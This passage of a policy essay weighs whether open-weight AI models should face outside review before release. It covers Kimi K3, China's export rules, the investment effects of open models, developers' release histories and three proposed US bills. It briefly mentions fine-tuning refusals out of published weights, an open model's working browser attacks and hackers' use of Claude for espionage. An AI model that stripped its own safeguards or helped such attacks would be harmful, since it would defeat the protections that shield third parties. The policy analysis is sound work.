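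This works well for hosted models. It also works for many crimes committed with open models, because police can identify a man who makes fake nude images of a colleague without the developer's help. It works badly when the attacker is abroad or anonymous, or when the harm is too large for later punishment to help much. When an attacker runs a model on his own machine, the developer may, by Stout's own test, be the party best placed to prevent the harm before it publishes the weights.

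### Kimi K3 and the China argument

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open model that came close to the best American ones at reasoning. Ramaswamy and Perault say its release made American lawmakers see the importance of helping American developers of open models compete. Moonshot caused a second shock on July 16, 2026, when it announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. It published the weights on July 27.

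K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites), according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). But it still trailed the leading models overall. Lambert thought it had cut the gap to perhaps three to five months, while the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated at least four months, and most likely six.

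David Sacks, an AI investor who advises the White House, responded the next day that America was "tying itself in knots", partly through the push for federal agencies to approve models before release. The argument is that Chinese developers will publish their models regardless of what Washington does, so American limits would remove only American models and the world would build on Chinese ones. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* points out that most governments, universities and start-ups can't afford to train a frontier model, and many can't rely entirely on expensive closed ones. Whoever supplies their open models will influence technical standards and earn much of the money.

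Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, according to Just Security, which cautions that downloads are not the same as products or revenue. Ramaswamy and Perault say open Chinese models accounted for as much as 30 percent of all AI use in some weeks of 2025. That figure comes from a study with OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Its customers are mostly developers who compare models, so they aren't a fair sample of everyone who uses AI.

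Hedlin (2026) makes a safety version of the argument in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Hedlin thinks American developers are best placed to invent safeguards that still work after release, and that more dangerous Chinese models will spread if American developers stop releasing open models. Hedlin wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety. Under that plan, someone other than the developer would judge whether a model was safe enough to qualify.

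China took its lead while American developers were free to publish whatever they liked, which weakens this argument. Ramaswamy and Perault think the talk of licences and bans after 2022 put companies off. Perhaps it did, but Meta published three generations of Llama in those years. American companies kept their best models closed mainly because they could sell access to them.

Judged by marginal risk, the argument is strong for an American model no better than K3 but much weaker for one well ahead of every open rival. Publishing the stronger model would also give it to Chinese developers. Lambert thinks the dangers of current models have been exaggerated, but still writes that publishing a model truly alone at the frontier "poses serious risks."

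### Why Chinese companies publish, and whether Beijing will let them

Moonshot's servers couldn't keep up with demand for K3, and the company stopped taking new subscribers within days. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, says that publishing the weights lets a company short of chips use the computers that other hosts have already bought. Moonshot can still sell its own subscriptions and access. Trust is another reason to publish weights. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes Li Zixuan of Z.ai as saying that American customers "just don't accept your API", meaning access through a Chinese company's servers.

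Cheung and Wang also explain why the Chinese state has gone along with this. Chinese chipmakers can tune their products to models whose weights they have. Ministries, banks and the army can run the models offline, so no foreign supplier can cut them off. Poorer countries that adopt Chinese models may also adopt Chinese technical standards.

But Beijing has also considered limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, and in July officials discussed this with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). One idea was to stop foreigners from downloading the weights while letting them use the models online, according to a Financial Times report cited in TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. Ten days after the first of these reports,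 Xi Jinping publicly called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" in AI.

The draft rules of October 16 are milder than the July discussions. They would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports, but AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they leave out online access and anything already public. According to the commerce ministry's explanation in 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), open-source releases would get automatic licences, so a company could in effect export as soon as it files. The draft would also ban exports of technology for AI-driven malware, but it isn't clear how that would apply to an open model that is good at writing malware.

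Exporters of the listed technologies have had to register since the day the draft came out. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release by October 22, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). No American developer faces a government procedure like this before publishing weights. Registration is a formality for now, but officials could later make approval harder to get. Chen Bing, a scholar at Nankai University, has proposed tighter rules, with a simple filing for basic models, a security assessment for frontier models, and in principle no open release of technology that bears on national security.

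Webster (2026) observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that people have predicted since early 2025 that Beijing would close its models, yet the releases have continued. Alibaba, which used to keep its largest models closed, published the weights of a 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen model in August. Washington would be unwise to plan on China closing its models, but it also can't assume that Beijing will always allow open release. If Beijing did hold back its strongest models, a comparable American release would add more risk than it would today, because nobody could download a Chinese equivalent.

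### Do open weights discourage investment?

Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI and now works at OpenAI, has a different objection. In a July 17 post (reproduced in full in onusoz, 2026), he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI progress. A company spends billions on a model and earns the money back by charging more than the model costs to run. When a similar model becomes free to download, customers won't pay as much, and investors put less into the next model. Ball expects a world dominated by open models to end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as a public service.

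Suppose a company spends $3 billion on a model and earns $500 million a month from it, after running costs, until an equally good open model appears. The company makes $1.5 billion if its lead lasts nine months but loses $1 billion if it lasts only four. In practice, revenue wouldn't stop as soon as the open model appeared, since customers also pay for reliability and support, but a shorter lead makes the investment harder to recover.

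Stout replies that a cheap product is not communism. Private companies supply most open-source software. Linux does much of what Windows does, and it became the basis of Android and much of cloud computing. Profits moved to other products. Stout argues that customers who still want the best model will pay for it, and that those who prefer the free one have decided the best isn't worth the price. Ball can't claim both that the frontier stays valuable and that open models will destroy investment in it.

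Stout is right about communism but too hasty about investment. A frontier model can be very valuable and still lose money if rivals match it within four months. Patents exist to solve this problem in other industries. Linux is also a poor comparison, because nobody had to spend billions on each new version before it could earn anything. Lambert, who favours open models, accepts that they reduce investment in frontier AI. He thinks this is good because it gives society more time to deal with new capabilities, and he doesn't expect it to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies.

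So Ball may be right about the effect without giving the government a reason to block releases. Companies often undercut each other, and regulators don't normally forbid a cheaper product to protect the leader's profits. On safety, Ball wrote that models like K3 make the world slightly more dangerous, though not enough for people to notice, and that later ones will be different.

### What developers have done with the choice

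Meta gave LLaMA's weights to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted them publicly online. That June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask how the company had assessed the risks. Zuckerberg released the weights of later versions openly, and argued in July 2024 that this was safer and cost Meta little because its business didn't depend on selling access to models. Meta didn't release the weights of its 2026 flagship, Muse Spark, but in August it was planning to publish those of the next version.

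OpenAI completed its staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 after finding no strong evidence of misuse. With GPT-3 in 2020, it sold access instead of releasing the weights, citing both safety and the need for revenue. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, as quoted in Neuron Makers' *Open Versus Closed*. OpenAI published gpt-oss that August, after delaying the release for more safety tests.

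**Google** has been the most consistent. It has published its smaller Gemma models since February 2024 and kept Gemini, its flagship, closed throughout.

xAI published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024, less than three weeks after its founder, Elon Musk, sued OpenAI for abandoning a promise to share its technology. Musk withdrew that suit in June and filed another in federal court in August. xAI didn't publish the weights of Grok 2.5 until August 2025, when it had newer models to sell. As of July 2026, it had not published the weights of Grok 4.5, its best model at the time.

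Companies make most of these decisions for business reasons. They tend to publish weights when they are behind or earn their money elsewhere, and to stop when they have a leading model to sell. Z.ai, which kept its flagship closed in 2024, switched to open releases for similar reasons after R1's open release attracted so much attention. Safety has mostly affected how and when companies publish, as with the staged release of GPT-2 and the tests on gpt-oss.

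Profit and caution are hard to separate as motives because the most profitable models are usually also the most dangerous. Either motive could lead a company to keep its best model closed. Learning which is stronger would require a case where a developer stood to gain a lot from publishing a model but permanently withheld it as too dangerous. There is no clear case of this in the records of these four companies.

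So far, developers' choices have preserved the gap that gives defenders time to prepare. But no developer has promised to maintain it, and a company that falls behind has a good business reason to close it. If such a company trained a model with dangerous new abilities, it could win users and hurt its rivals by publishing the weights, while other people would suffer most of the harm from any misuse.

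## What would outside review look like, and could it work?

A developer that publishes weights gains users and publicity, and takes customers from its rivals. If someone misuses the model, strangers bear most of the harm. Suppose a release is worth $100 million to the company and carries a 2 percent chance of causing $20 billion of damage. The expected damage is $400 million, but the company will probably pay little of it, so it still gains by publishing. Economists use the same argument to justify pollution rules.

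However, much of the benefit of an open model goes to hospitals, researchers and start-ups that never pay the developer, so a company may also publish too little. It can release a withheld model later, but it can't recall a dangerous one after publishing it. The case for outside review is therefore strongest for the few models that might cause very large harm, and weak for open models in general.

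### The argument since 2023

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, made this case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They thought open release had mostly done good up to then, but that some models in the near future would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They looked for other ways to achieve what people want from openness. Outside researchers could test a model through structured access, and developers could release it in stages. To spread power over AI, governments could give the public a say in how companies run their models, which Seger and colleagues thought might work better than releasing weights.

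Structured access is now common, but the developer still decides who gets it and may refuse a researcher who wants to publish embarrassing results.

The three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks disagree about open release. Geoffrey Hinton has compared publishing the weights of large models to selling nuclear weapons in an electronics shop. He argues that few groups can afford to train a frontier model but many can afford to fine-tune one. Yoshua Bengio supports open-source software in general but doesn't think a company should decide alone whether to publish a dangerous model. Yann LeCun, who worked at Meta until late 2025, thinks today's language models are nowhere near that dangerous. He worries more that a few companies will control the systems through which people get their information. In November 2025, after Anthropic reported that hackers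 had used Claude in an espionage campaign, LeCun accused the company of scaring people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence.

Evidence from 2026 supports both sides. An open model has built working attacks on a widely used browser, which makes the danger of releasing weights harder to dismiss. But Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone in June, which showed that people who depend on one company's model can lose access to it.

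### Testing, blocking and licensing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory tests before release for cyber risks, biological risks and alignment (whether the model does what its developers intend). In the position Anthropic published in July, he opposes a ban on open weights and would exempt less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, from the tests. He says testing should settle whether an open model is riskier than a closed one. He also doubts the open letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, an attacker might quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while vaccinating everyone would take years.

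Amodei doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails. Critics also see a commercial motive. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, accused Anthropic of wanting to outlaw whatever makes open-weight models useful. He pointed out that the company has never released one.

In October, after Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, critics accused the company of wanting rules that were too weak. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill might make it legally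 harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. Masnick and Hashim both think Anthropic is protecting its business, but Masnick expects rules that hurt its open rivals, while Hashim sees rules too weak to restrain Anthropic itself. Even if one of them is right about the motive, that doesn't settle whether mandatory testing is a good idea.

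MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, would add a ban on models that fail. One objection is that anyone can strip an open model's safeguards after it passes. MacCarthy replies that people can fine-tune safeguards out of closed models too. That is only partly right, because the developer of a closed model can inspect a fine-tuning job and close the customer's account. A better answer is to strip the safeguards before testing the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

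Licensing is stricter than a government power to block releases, which lets a developer publish unless an official objects. Under licensing, the developer has to wait for an official to agree, so a slow or understaffed agency stops releases without deciding anything. In 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a licensing system run by an independent body. Their framework, published by Blumenthal's office, gave GPT-4 as an example of a model whose developer would need to register. Anyone can now download models much stronger than GPT-4, so a threshold fixed at that level would soon have covered hundreds of harmless products.

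### One model under three bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposed federal bills that would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act dates from July, and she has since revised it. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

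| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | Developer needs approval | Model must meet government standards |
| How the government blocks a model | Emergency order by the Commerce Secretary (July version) | Refusal of approval | Order by the Commerce Secretary |

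Suppose an American start-up has earned $200 million and spent $1.5 billion on AI development over the past three years. It trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and plans to publish the weights on March 1. In February its engineers find that the model can carry out a complete attack on a simulated corporate network. Assume each bill is in force and treats open and closed models alike.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act covers the model because its training took more than 10^26 operations. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the start-up would have to publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and report catastrophic risks to the new regulator. But only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must have a private verifier assess them continuously. No outsider would have to test this model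 before March 1. The start-up could publish its report on the model's capabilities and risks on the same day it releases the weights.

The Commerce Secretary could still stop the release for 45 days on a preliminary finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", then for renewable 90-day periods after a full written finding. The risk must be of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, nearly the same figures as in Anthropic's draft. When the danger is help with a weapon, the bill counts only marginal risk, meaning help the public can't already get. On that test, the Secretary probably couldn't stop a model no better than Kimi K3, but might be able to stop one well ahead of it. The order is useful only if the start-up reports the problem in February. If Commerce hears about it on March 2, it can order the company to stop distributing the weights, but thousands of people may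 already have them.

Under the MONITOR Act, the start-up would need approval before publishing its weights. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising the Trump administration's current approach, though that approach now exempts open models. Requiring approval suits open weights better than an emergency order, because the government decides while the developer still holds the only copies, but it also gives the government the most power to delay a harmless model.

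Testing under the SAFE AI Act would find the problem earliest, because government evaluators would examine the model before the start-up's own staff could use it. The Commerce Secretary could then forbid its release. The Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures, including the testing, would start 18 months after the bill became law. If that happened in January 2027, testing would start in July 2028. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, which suggests they will match today's best closed models by about July 2027, a year before testing would begin.

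If the start-up publishes the weights, someone could fine-tune the model to remove its refusals. The July FRONTIER Act adds the computing used for any "substantial modification" to that of the original training, so whoever makes such a modification could count as a frontier developer. But removing refusals might take 10^20 operations, less than a millionth of the original total. Whether that is substantial would depend on rules the regulator would still have to write. The SAFE AI draft makes developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. That seems to cover a model that breaks into a company without being told to, but not one that does so on a criminal's instructions. It is less clear who would be liable if someone else's fine-tuning caused the unintended action.

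### Why open models might need lower triggers

None of this settles how dangerous a model must be before review begins. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, proposes stricter triggers for open models than for closed ones, based on what each developer can still control after release. A closed developer can judge its model with filters, account checks and monitoring in place, but an open developer has to judge the most dangerous version that a skilled and well-funded team could make from the weights. Such a team can also post its altered version online for people who lack the skill to make it themselves.

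Suppose a closed model and an open model are identical, and each can complete 20 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack. If the closed model's filters stop nearly every attacker, its developer might reasonably call the risk tolerable. The open model's developer can't count on any filter, so the same ability may justify delaying release. Tse and colleagues also consider how well society can cope. Once defenders have fixed the weaknesses a model could exploit, it may be safe to publish even if it wasn't a year earlier.

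The framework sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish a green model's weights in full, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one. Z.ai gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 first, then opened it to more users through its own service, and published the weights only after further safety checks. Yet GLM-5.3 broke into Firefox in Epoch AI's test. The delay gave defenders some warning, but Z.ai still decided for itself that the model was safe enough to publish. The framework is guidance for developers, and nobody can punish a company for ignoring it.

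### Can anyone test well enough?

*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a June op-ed in the Washington Examiner, points out that nobody can yet say when a model has been tested enough to count as safe. It supports licensed private verifiers because they would attract money and talent to a field that now consists of a few small groups. But under the FRONTIER Act, a July bill, the developer would hire its own verifier, much as a company hires its auditor, so a verifier that often finds danger may lose customers. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry.

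Government testers avoid that conflict but need staff. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a testing requirement is only as strong as the capacity of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. But with about five frontier companies to cover, government testing could be faster and more independent than an industry of private verifiers built from scratch.

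A rule that requires proof of safety can't work without such a proof, but a narrower rule could. Reviewers would look for specific dangerous abilities that existing open models lack, and the developer could release the weights if the reviewers found none within a fixed time. They would miss some dangers, but they would still catch a model that could plainly do something new and harmful. Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups went further in a September 16 letter to the Senate, asking for binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits.

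### Copies abroad

A ban can't delete weights that people have already downloaded. MacCarthy replies that most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face and run large models on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. Enforcing a ban through these companies works better for large models than for small ones. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory at four bits each, far more than a home computer has. But a small model trained on K3's outputs might fit on a laptop, and a foreign intelligence service has its own data centres.

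MacCarthy compares the ban to gun laws, which do good even though some criminals still get guns. A ban on weights is harder to justify if it mainly affects the law-abiding. Amodei argues that stopping legitimate American businesses from using Chinese models does little to prevent attacks, because those businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. Blocking an American developer before it publishes weights is much more effective, because there are no copies to find yet.

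MacCarthy would let foreign companies sell in the United States only if their models passed American safety tests, and would use that requirement as leverage in talks with China. Amodei also thinks testing would have to be global to work, and that China might agree to it at least for biological weapons, because they threaten China too. Without an agreement, American review could give defenders extra time only until a Chinese company published an equivalent model.

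### Liability and small developers

California tried to make developers responsible for what others did with their models. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. The bill required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and other very large harms. Someone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning such a model, and used enough computing power, took over responsibility for the new version. Otherwise, the original developer remained responsible. Removing safeguards costs far less than $10 million, so developers of open models feared lawsuits over changes they couldn't prevent.

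Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, and LeCun opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, mainly because it singled out expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, so the veto didn't settle whether open developers should be liable. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills moved away from liability and towards transparency, partly in response to the controversy.

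A "reasonable care" standard would not necessarily rule out open release. A court could consider what the developer did while it still controlled the model, such as whether it filtered the training data and tested an altered version. Lawmakers could also offer a safe harbour, which would protect developers who passed an approved review from some lawsuits over later misuse. California's SB 813 of 2025 originally offered certified developers such a defence. A safe harbour would give open developers a reason to seek review, but if it covered all such lawsuits, they would have little reason to look for dangers the reviewers had missed. The Institute for Security and Technology opposes a blanket safe harbour on the grounds that without liability for severe harm, developers would face no consequences for neglecting their other duties.

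Review may also favour large companies over small ones. OpenAI publicly supported licensing in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, when it had one of the few models that would have needed a licence. If a review took a month, a start-up that expected to lead other open developers for only two months would lose half its lead, while a large company could sell its existing products in the meantime. The FRONTIER Act exempts smaller companies from its heaviest duties, but this also means no verifier would have to see the start-up's model. A threshold based on what a model can do would avoid this gap, and public funding for the tests would keep costs down for small developers.

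### Free speech

A law that requires permission before publication may conflict with the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code can be speech. But it upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

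Weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech than source code does, because nobody writes them by hand and people can't read them for ideas as programmers read code. But researchers do study weights, and courts are especially suspicious of rules that stop publication in advance. American courts haven't settled whether weights are protected. A narrow rule against releasing models with a demonstrated ability to cause severe harm would probably be easier to defend than a general ban on open weights, particularly if it set a short deadline for review and allowed a quick appeal.

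### What voters want

Polls show strong support for AI safety rules. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9 percent wanted it to develop AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. More recently, Hashim and colleagues cite a *Transformer* poll that found voters want the next president to back a slowdown in AI.

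The Gallup question didn't mention open weights or who should approve a release. It also combined AI safety with data security, which many people care about for other reasons. A voter could want strict rules and still want free models that no large company controls. These results count against leaving AI companies without rules, but lawmakers can't use them to choose between testing, a power to block releases, and licensing.
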